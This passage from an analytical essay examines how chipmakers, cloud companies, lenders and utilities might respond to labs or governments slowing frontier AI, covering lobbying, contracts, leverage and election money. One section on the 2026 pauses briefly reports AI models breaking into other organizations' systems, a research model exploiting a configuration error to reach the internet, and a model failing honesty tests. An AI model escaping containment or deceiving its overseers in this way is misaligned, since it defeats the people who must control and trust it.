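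The suppliers don't share one position on the pace of frontier AI. The chipmakers' and cloud companies' answers broadly match the market's split on 14 September, when shares in chipmakers fell and shares in most large cloud companies rose. The suppliers agree more about construction, since none proposed building fewer data centers. In November, candidates who opposed data-center expansion won elections in Texas and Georgia, and AMD's shares fell by as much as 17% in a day. Su called the market "a little bit short-sighted" and defended investing ahead of demand, according to Kollmann in *AMD CEO Lisa Su Calls This Market Moment ‘Short-Sighted’ on AI Spending*.

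### The fight over who gets the chips

Talking to journalists commits a company to little, so a bill that forced companies to choose sides is a better test of whether they act together. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. It would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Senate added a version to its annual defence bill that October.

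Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that its sales abroad didn't deprive American customers of chips and that the bill would restrict competition. Huang called the bill even more harmful than an earlier chip export rule that Nvidia had also fought.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff it did too. Anthropic also supported it. So Nvidia's largest customers were working against the company in Congress.

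A small example shows why. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, American companies want 90 and Chinese companies want 30. Without the bill, Nvidia could send 20 to China to keep its customers there, which would leave the Americans 10 short. With the bill, the Americans would get all 90 and could compete with Chinese cloud companies that had only 10. Nvidia would sell every chip either way, but under the bill it would risk losing the Chinese market to local chipmakers.

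Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its newest, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. Nvidia had got its way against two of its biggest customers and one of the labs. But the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had also opposed the bill, so Nvidia's lobbying may not have decided the outcome.

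The episode is strong evidence that the suppliers don't act as one bloc on every issue they care about. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a slowdown, because the bill would have changed who got the chips without reducing the number Nvidia could make. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could disagree about who gets chips first and still agree that deliveries should continue.

Because Nvidia's chips are scarce, it could in principle pressure its customers to side with it politically by serving loyal ones first. Any fear of this didn't stop Microsoft and Amazon from supporting the bill, although Amazon's preference for private talks may reflect some caution.

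### Where the suppliers do work together

Some of the suppliers belong to the same organizations, but these have narrower purposes than resisting a slowdown. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum includes both the labs and three of their main suppliers, and supporting common safety standards would fit its purpose better than campaigning against them.

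The Data Center Coalition is closer to the kind of organization a bloc would need. This trade association represents large cloud companies and data-center developers in disputes over electricity, taxes and planning. It already has the staff and members to oppose government limits on construction. But its interests can conflict with those of other suppliers. When the utility AEP Ohio proposed its minimum-take tariff, the Coalition joined Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in asking regulators for softer terms. The regulators sided with AEP Ohio in 2025.

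No organization appears to have united the chipmakers, cloud companies, lenders and utilities against a slowdown of frontier AI, and the suppliers don't seem to have published a joint letter against Amodei's proposal. They may have coordinated in private, but the public disagreement between Huang and Nadella makes a settled common position unlikely.

Contracts can also set suppliers against each other when a project slows down. When its New Mexico site was delayed, Oracle gave notice under a force majeure clause, which lets a company postpone its obligations because of events outside its control. A source told Reuters that the site had trouble securing power and was running a year late. The notice protects Oracle, but the delay costs the investment firm Blue Owl money, because Blue Owl has about $3 billion in the project and earns a lower return until construction ends. Blue Owl said that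 it and Oracle remained "fully aligned", and both companies presumably want the power sooner. If a government limit caused such a delay, they might lobby together against the limit while arguing over who should pay for the delay.

### Resistance without coordination

Suppliers can defeat a limit without forming a bloc if several of them resist it for their own reasons. The fight over the export rule that Huang mentioned shows how this can happen. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, and Oracle wanted to put them in data centers abroad. Both publicly criticized the rule. Microsoft later asked the Trump administration to ease it because it limited data centers in countries where Microsoft was investing. The administration dropped the rule in May 2025,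 though it also had its own objections.

Suppose five suppliers separately oppose a limit, and each has an independent 20% chance of stopping it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even though they don't coordinate.

A bloc would still matter, because a government could otherwise bargain with the companies one at a time. It could exempt chips that serve customers, protect existing contracts or let half-finished data centers open. If such terms satisfied three of the five suppliers, the chance that the other two would stop the limit would fall to 36%. Members of a disciplined bloc would refuse those terms until every member got what it wanted. The suppliers' different interests therefore make some limits easier to pass, but only if the government designs them to exploit those differences.

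### Words and spending

Approval of pacing is also weak evidence that a company would accept a slowdown, because a company can approve of pacing without ordering fewer chips. Nadella said the industry should make pacing "more than just talk". Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, doubted that it would, and compared the proposed slowdown to a car going from 200 miles an hour to 195. *Full speed ahead* (Albertson, 2026) describes how the industry that supplies the labs was still expanding fast in the week after Amodei's essay.

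But high spending doesn't prove the cloud companies were insincere. They had planned most of their autumn spending before the debate began. They could also use the new capacity to serve customers or test models for safety. Jassy said Amazon had already sold its capacity for 2026, nearly all of it for 2027 and much of it for 2028, so it would have to break promises to customers if it suddenly stopped building.

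Server orders would be a better sign of whether a cloud company supports a slowdown than building orders. Jassy said that Amazon has to commit to a data center about two years before it opens, but buys the servers and network equipment only a few months ahead. If it didn't need to fill a building, it could choose not to buy them. A cloud company that meant to support a slowdown could therefore cut its chip orders within months, and Nvidia would see the drop well before anyone noticed fewer buildings.

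## What suppliers can do to a lab that slows down

A single supplier can pressure a lab. A lab that slows down still needs chips, money and customers, and a company such as Google provides all three. But most suppliers also need the lab, so carrying out a threat against it may hurt the supplier too.

### Emerson's principle

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it:

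power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A if it badly wants something A can provide, and less if B can easily get that thing elsewhere. Emerson defined A's power over B as how much of B's resistance A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Each party can have a lot of power over the other, and the one that depends less has the advantage.

Suppose a lab would lose $10 billion by leaving its cloud company, and the cloud company would lose $4 billion by replacing the lab. The lab would accept demands costing up to $10 billion to avoid a split, so the cloud company has the advantage. If a contract with a second cloud company then reduces the lab's loss from leaving to $3 billion, the lab has the advantage.

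Labs have been reducing their dependence on any single supplier. OpenAI loosened its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists large contracts between Anthropic and at least eight suppliers. But Anthropic told investors that moving work between suppliers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, according to Hindustan Times.

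Slowing down can also make a lab less dependent on its suppliers, because it needs less new capacity and less new money. But it still needs capacity to serve its existing customers and money to pay its bills.

### Votes and board seats

Suppliers have almost no formal power over Anthropic's decisions. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners". Even if Microsoft and Nvidia held ordinary shares, they couldn't outvote the founders, because all ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

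Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The New York Times reported in 2025, from court documents, that the same was true of Google. Their agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap. Amazon held more than 12% at the share sale, so presumably it had waived the cap or the cap counts shares differently. The caps matter less than the lack of votes, because a larger stake without votes would give Amazon no more say.

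A supplier that owns shares could still sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's stock sue if they think directors have failed to do so. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Amazon would therefore be unlikely to win a suit over a pause that Anthropic's board adopted for safety reasons.

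The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can replace them. Microsoft owns about a quarter of the company but has no board seat. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A shareholder would therefore have little basis for challenging a pause made for safety.

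Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI would buy non-voting shares. OpenAI hasn't published its full agreements with Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which might let these companies veto some financial decisions, such as issuing new shares. A veto could matter if OpenAI needed money during a slowdown, but it would not let the companies order OpenAI to train a model.

Microsoft's most useful right is probably its licence to OpenAI's models and products, which the two companies extended to 2032 when OpenAI restructured. If OpenAI stopped releasing new models, Microsoft could keep selling the old ones. The licence makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's goodwill, but it doesn't give Microsoft access to models that OpenAI decides not to train.

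### Withholding money

Amazon and Google can withhold some investment from Anthropic if it misses the computing and revenue targets in their agreements. They could withhold at most about $45 billion, roughly a third of the cash Anthropic had at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic could do without that money for a year or two.

Rijo describes a more unusual lending agreement, under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a kind of IOU, from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry yearly interest of 9%, or 13% during a "Breach Period", and unpaid interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic had issued the full $42 billion, a year at the higher rate would cost it about $1.8 billion more. Anthropic could presumably train less without triggering the higher rate, as long as it met its obligations. But it would have to pay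 the rent in cash if Broadcom stopped accepting notes.

OpenAI is more vulnerable to a loss of funding. Its payments to Microsoft alone equal most of its reported revenue, and investors had become cautious by December. Its suppliers could refuse to join its next funding round, and Nvidia could refuse to guarantee more leases. Other investors might take this as a sign that OpenAI was in trouble. But suppliers that expect large payments from OpenAI would risk losing them by withdrawing support.

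### Giving capacity to a rival

Nvidia and the cloud companies decide who gets new computing capacity when it is scarce. If a lab gives up its place in the queue, a supplier can offer that place to another lab and may have little capacity left when the first lab wants to expand again. This could make a lab reluctant to pause for long, even if no supplier threatened it.

A cloud company can't so easily take away capacity it has already promised. Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver, so Amazon would lose Anthropic's payments for any chips it gave to someone else, and Anthropic could claim breach of contract. A material breach by Amazon is also the only event that would let Anthropic cancel its minimum commitment.

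Nvidia has more freedom with chips it hasn't yet promised to anyone, but its leverage is limited because labs have their own chip projects and rent chips from Google and Amazon. If Nvidia punished a lab for slowing down, that lab and its rivals would have another reason to use other companies' chips or their own.

### Holding the lab to its payments

Suppliers can put pressure on a lab that slows down simply by refusing to reduce what it has already agreed to pay. According to Mint, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. That half averages roughly $105 billion a year, far more than Anthropic's current revenue.

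A lab that slows down still owes its suppliers for the computing capacity it has contracted to rent. This pressure builds slowly, because the payments rise as the capacity arrives. It is also hard to escape, because the lab owes the same rent even if it promises to make AI safer. But a supplier gains from enforcing the contract only if the lab can pay. If the lab can't, the supplier can end up depending on the lab.

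OpenAI owes Oracle $60 billion a year. The figures below for what OpenAI and new tenants could pay are invented. If OpenAI can afford only $45 billion and Oracle insists on the full amount, OpenAI goes bankrupt and Oracle finds new tenants who together pay $36 billion a year. Oracle is then better off accepting any offer above $36 billion than forcing OpenAI into bankruptcy. If new tenants would pay $57 billion, Oracle has little reason to give OpenAI a discount.

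Oracle would be more likely to have to renegotiate if several labs slowed down together. It would be reluctant, because other customers could ask for the same discount and its lenders would worry about being repaid.

### Backing a competing model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can steer customers towards another model, which may be their strongest means of pressure in a long slowdown. Sales through their clouds made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could favour their own models and that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", Hindustan Times reports.

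The cloud companies also earn a lot from selling Claude. The fees Anthropic pays its sales partners, including these companies, rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If nearly all of that increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of their Claude sales. A cloud company that hid Claude from its customers would risk losing those fees, and some customers might buy directly from Anthropic.

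That risk shrinks as a paused lab's models fall behind. In the first month, most customers would probably still want the model they were already using. After a year, many might prefer a rival's newer one, and the cloud company could recommend it without annoying them. Microsoft could do this easily, since it already sells both labs' models.

### Microsoft and OpenAI's board crisis

Microsoft showed in November 2023 that a supplier can have great influence over a lab without a vote. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

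By Monday morning Satya Nadella had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

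Microsoft had other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. The news outlet Semafor reported that Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was computing power. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". But he publicly promised to keep supporting OpenAI. The job offer was more effective than a threat to cut off computing would have been, because it let OpenAI's employees leave together and continue their work.

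The crisis is weak evidence of how Microsoft would respond to a slowdown, because the board hadn't dismissed Altman to slow OpenAI down. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, had called for slower AI development two months earlier, but he said the board hadn't removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

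Microsoft's offer worked because most employees opposed the board. In 2026 the labs' leaders called for pacing, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support it. If employees agreed with a slowdown, few would accept a job offer from a supplier. A lab could still lose the researchers who most wanted to build larger models if the pause were long.

Anthropic gives its employees a special class of shares that give them votes on certain matters but no money. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. Since the shares pay nothing, the rule would probably do little to stop an employee from leaving.

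### How Abilene changed tenants

The planned expansion of a data center in Abilene, Texas, shows how suppliers respond when a lab doesn't take capacity they expected it to use. From mid-2025, Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe discussed expanding the site from 1.2 to about 2.0 gigawatts. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

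Nvidia then paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta as another tenant, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Insurance Journal (2026). They said Nvidia wanted to make sure the new buildings would hold its chips and not AMD's. Meta had agreed a month earlier to use 6 gigawatts of AMD equipment, so it could plausibly have installed AMD chips there.

By Kress's figures for sales per gigawatt, 0.8 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $14 billion to $32 billion, depending on the chip generation. The deposit was about 1% of that or less, so finding another tenant was a cheap way for Nvidia to protect a large sale.

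On 9 March, Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". Tom's Hardware points out that Oracle's statement didn't address whether the companies had dropped the expansion. Sachin Katti of OpenAI wrote that OpenAI had considered expanding the site but had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

On 27 March, three weeks after Bloomberg's report, Crusoe announced that it would build two data centers and a 900-megawatt power plant on the site for Microsoft rather than Meta. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports that the new buildings will bring the whole complex to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft, which took the capacity OpenAI had passed up, was also a large shareholder in OpenAI.

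OpenAI doesn't appear to have been penalized. Its larger agreement with Oracle, for 4.5 gigawatts, stayed in place, and five months later Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's leases in Ohio. But OpenAI was moving its growth elsewhere rather than slowing down, and it hadn't signed a lease for the expansion. Crusoe also found a tenant during a shortage. Abilene is therefore good evidence that a supplier can replace one lab at one site, but a weak guide to what would happen if a lab gave up capacity it had already contracted for.

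### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training between July and September 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's pause lasted about a month. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 11-day pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and OpenAI's internal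 use of its frontier models (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the model in late September, and that the safety tests it failed included tests of honesty. A month later, thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2, which suggests that OpenAI had given up on 6.1 but not on the next model.

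No supplier appears to have objected publicly to these decisions or changed a contract because of them. Nadella had welcomed pacing, and even Huang accepted that a lab might choose to pause by itself.

Suppliers kept doing business with the labs throughout. OpenAI bought more capacity from CoreWeave in the September quarter, and Amazon announced another agreement with OpenAI in October. Suppliers may have complained in private, but these deals make it unlikely that any large one was trying to punish OpenAI.

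Suppliers had very little reason to resist the pauses. If Microsoft had charged OpenAI only for the computing it used, and two thirds of that use had stopped for 11 days, Microsoft would have lost about $0.8 billion of the $10 billion that OpenAI paid it that quarter, or less than 1% of Microsoft's total revenue. Its actual loss was probably smaller, since OpenAI could use the capacity for safety work and had contracts to honour.

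Suppliers would probably have stayed quiet during such short pauses even if they would fight a long one. If, for example, the chance of silence was 95% for suppliers inclined to resist a long slowdown and 99% for those that weren't, their silence should lower an initial 50% estimate that they would resist to only 49%. A much better test would be a lab canceling or postponing large orders, or pausing long enough to miss one of Amazon's capacity milestones.

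### A year without larger training runs

Suppose a lab about the size of Anthropic announces that it will train nothing larger than its current models for a year, but will keep serving users and doing research. Its rivals don't slow down. The lab has $130 billion in cash and $70 billion in yearly revenue. It owes its computing suppliers $70 billion in the first year and $105 billion a year after that, and spends $25 billion a year on everything else.

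If revenue stays level, the lab spends $25 billion more than it earns in the first year and $60 billion more in the second. That leaves $45 billion, which runs out during the third year. If customers leave and revenue falls to $50 billion, the lab has only $5 billion left after two years. Either way, it can afford the planned year but then has to grow quickly, raise money or reduce its commitments.

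The table gives each supplier's likely best response if it does a large amount of business with this lab.

| Supplier | Likely best response | Reason not to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Keep delivering capacity and collecting rent, but withhold investment tied to new capacity | A failed lab would cost it rent and the value of its shares |
| Google | Keep renting chips to the lab and promote Gemini to its customers | It can win customers without breaking a contract |
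| Microsoft | Keep selling the lab's models and recommend newer ones where they are better | Customers want a choice, and it earns fees on the lab's sales |
| Nvidia | Sell the chips the lab doesn't order to its rivals and refuse new guarantees | It wants the lab's orders after the pause, and may owe money if the lab fails |
| AMD | Keep any shares the lab hasn't yet earned | It has no need to punish a lab that already loses a reward |
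| Broadcom | Keep accepting notes as rent while the lab meets its terms | It guarantees debt that the lab's rent repays |
| Oracle | Demand full payment at first, slow work on unfinished sites and renegotiate if the lab's revenue falls | It might not be able to replace so large a customer |
| CoreWeave | Insist on prompt payment and line up other tenants | It needs the rent for its own debts, so it can't afford a long dispute |
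| Lenders | Refuse new loans or charge more for them | Existing loans keep earning interest while tenants pay |
| Utilities | Charge the minimum payments and delay new plants | Regulators set their prices, so they can't charge a lab more for slowing down |

None of these companies has a good reason to cut off a lab that still pays them. A lab that slowed down would face the most pressure from falling behind its rivals and from larger bills in the second year. Suppliers could add to that pressure by promoting other models and refusing to lend, but they would mostly be protecting their own business, and they might treat a lab that fell behind by accident the same way.

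A supplier with other customers waiting might help a lab slow down. Suppose the lab owes Amazon $20 billion for capacity it no longer needs, and other customers would pay $18 billion for it. If the lab pays Amazon $5 billion to be released from the contract, Amazon collects $23 billion, $3 billion more than the lab owed, and the lab saves $15 billion. If several labs tried this at once, the capacity might sell for only $10 billion. Amazon would then collect $15 billion from the same deal, so it would do better to hold the lab to its contract for as long as the lab could pay.

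## What suppliers can do about a government that wants a slowdown

Suppliers lobby officials, give money and use their access to the president. They can also influence a government without acting, because officials who fear a fall in investment or share prices may reject a slowdown before any supplier objects. When a government leaves the industry alone, it is hard to tell from outside which kind of influence was responsible. Suppliers can't put pressure on a government by withholding capacity or credit, because it doesn't need their next data center in the way a lab does.

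### Lobbying budgets

Companies must report their spending on US federal lobbying each quarter. In 2025 Amazon spent $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia's total was about seven times its 2024 total. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million. Counts can differ because companies may choose between two legal definitions of lobbying.

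Lobbying spending rose further in 2026. Alphabet spent $5.3 million between April and June, Microsoft about $3 million and Nvidia $1.25 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Oracle spent $2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Nvidia then spent $2.15 million in the third quarter, its highest quarterly total up to then.

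These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, and much of it has little to do with the pace of AI. In early 2026 Microsoft's lobbying subjects included tax, software patents and AI in education, while Google's included copyright and children's online safety. AMD and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). According to Legis1, Nvidia's targets include the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In the third quarter Nvidia lobbied on subjects including 6G networks, quantum computing and "responsible AI design", according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

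None of these subjects is a cap on training or a general slowdown. OpenAI came closer when it lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share information, since labs might need that protection to coordinate a slowdown.

In its record quarter for lobbying, Nvidia spent about as much as it takes in as revenue in two and a half minutes. A company that expected Congress to limit its sales would probably spend far more. Either the suppliers thought a federal slowdown was unlikely in 2026, or they had cheaper ways to prevent one.

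### Election money

A super PAC is a fund that can spend unlimited money on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that helped defeat critics of that industry in 2024. Leading the Future supports a single national approach to AI regulation and opposes candidates who want stricter rules.

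The table combines figures from *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) and *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

| Group | What it wants | Main known donors | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million; the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million | $125 million by its own count |
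| Public First Action | More government oversight of AI | Anthropic, about $40 million | $80 million |
| Meta's two state-level funds | State politicians friendly to AI | Meta | $65 million |

Leading the Future's smaller donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* adds Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir.

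No chipmaker, cloud company, neocloud or utility appears among these donors. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz account for nearly all of the $50.3 million that Leading the Future's main committee reported raising directly. Suppliers could have given to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also have ordinary political action committees, which can legally give at most $5,000 per candidate in each election. Nvidia didn't have one in February 2026. On the public record, almost all the money in the AI super PACs came from venture investors, labs and people who work at them, and some of it funded opposing campaigns.

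The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future's biggest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. It spent about $8 million against him.

Both networks then largely withdrew from the general election. Critics quoted in newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026) think AI and data centres had become so unpopular that candidates no longer wanted Leading the Future's help. The Brockmans cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees who favour stricter regulation objected.

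Leading the Future's wins in November came mostly in safe seats, and it lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In South Carolina, it and an allied fund spent $4.8 million backing a Republican senator who lost. Its opponents also had mixed results. Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, and two candidates opposed by Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

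Democrats won both the House and the Senate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that winning candidates in Texas and Ohio, where many data centers are being built, campaigned on unease about them. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters had many other reasons to turn against Republicans, so the election results don't measure opposition to AI alone. But after these results, politicians would have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did when Bores lost in June.

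### Nvidia's licences for China

Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China is the clearest case of a supplier changing national policy, and it depended much more on Huang's meetings with Trump than on lobbying budgets. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments.

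On a call with investors in May 2025, Huang criticised the H20 rule but not Trump, whom he praised for scrapping the broader AI diffusion rule. Fortune (2025) noted the contradiction. Feiner's *Trump wanted to break up Nvidia* describes how Trump once considered splitting up the company and later praised Huang.

In July 2025, days after the two men met, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. The following month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few of the chips.

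Huang then sought permission to sell a better chip. On 3 December he met Trump and, separately, Republican senators (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting* reports that he and Trump discussed the export limits. Five days later Trump allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 can do more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20, the chip Nvidia had originally fought to sell.

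By late February 2026, Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 sales that the new policy permitted, and it didn't know whether China would let the chips in. In April, Huang again complained that export limits had devastated Nvidia's position in China, according to Mediaite. He joined Trump's trip to Beijing the next month.

Other factors besides Huang's access may have contributed to the change. American officials linked the H20 licences to a deal over China's exports of rare-earth magnets, and David Sacks argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But Trump twice reversed his own administration's policy after meeting Huang, against the wishes of many members of Congress from both parties, so the meetings probably made some difference.

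The case is a weaker guide to how a fight over a slowdown would go. Trump could grant the licences without a vote in Congress, and he could present the government's share of the revenue as a gain for taxpayers. Suppliers who wanted to stop a law would have to persuade many more people, although blocking a change is usually easier than securing one.

Other suppliers have access to the White House too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison sit on its AI advisory council. The White House named Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the donors to Trump's new ballroom, and Huang said he was "proud and delighted" to contribute, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO ‘proud and delighted’ to support Trump ballroom* (2025). In Boak's *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (2026), Huang describes Trump phoning him in the middle of the night.

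### The phone call and the accord

Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage on 14 September 2026, and Huang put him on speakerphone for about five minutes. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump called the warnings about AI "a hoax". Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* reports that he also criticised states that refuse permits for data centers, which he called "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Tiền Phong, citing TechCrunch, reports that the audience applauded when Huang promised not to let a slowdown happen.

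Trump conceded that the country had to be "a little bit careful", but said this "doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). Raj also reports that Trump had attacked Amodei's proposal on social media before making the call, so Huang can't have talked him into that position on stage. Their earlier conversations may have helped to form it, but Trump had long supported data-center construction and had his own reasons to like it.

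On 29 September the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Nvidia is the only signatory that mainly supplies the others. It has no frontier model that competes with ChatGPT or Claude, so audits of such models would burden it little. Infobae describes the accord as a commitment to self-regulation. It doesn't limit training or chip purchases, so Nvidia could sign it while still opposing a common limit.

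An accord of this kind could make a binding slowdown less likely, because officials can point to it when voters ask for rules. It could also make a binding slowdown easier to enforce later, since outside auditors would learn how each lab trains its models. We can't tell from Nvidia's signature which outcome the company expects.

### Lindblom's prison

In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses influence governments even when they don't try to. In a market economy, a government relies on companies to invest and hire, and it usually can't order them to do so. When a new policy makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, unemployment rises, and voters blame the officials in office. Lindblom called this an automatic punishment. It happens even if no company threatens anyone or wants to change the policy.

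The "prison" in his title confines policymaking. Officials learn to expect the punishment and drop ideas that would cause it, often before anyone proposes them publicly. A count of lobbying victories would miss these ideas.

Lindblom's argument also applies to a cap on AI training, but he mostly had in mind policies with some other aim, such as cleaner air, that reduce investment as a side effect, while many forms of slowdown reduce it on purpose. A government that wants fewer giant training sites will expect companies to stop building them, so it can plan for the lost investment, for example by phasing in the cap or spending more on other construction.

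The political scientist David Vogel raised a broader objection in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989). American companies lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s, even though governments depended on them then too. Vogel thought companies had less influence when the economy was doing well, because the public took growth for granted. If he is right, officials would be most willing to slow AI during a boom and least willing just after a crash, when the suppliers would be financially weakest.

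### How much of the economy depends on AI spending

The strength of the automatic punishment would depend on how much growth comes from AI. In January 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that investment in AI-related categories had added nearly one percentage point to American growth in the first nine months of 2025, or about 39% of the total. Those categories include software and equipment that have nothing to do with AI. A month later, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

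The main reason for the difference is imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and then subtract whatever part of it came from abroad. Take Huang's estimate of the cost of one gigawatt of capacity. If builders import everything they buy from Nvidia, then

$60 billion of investment − $40 billion of imports = $20 billion added to American GDP

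This correction may go too far, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and keeps a large profit on each one, and trade statistics don't always capture that income well. The true contribution is probably between the two estimates, and closer to Hatzius's than to the headline figure.

Growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. Suppose AI investment rises from $400 billion to $700 billion in a $31 trillion economy, and two thirds of it is imported.

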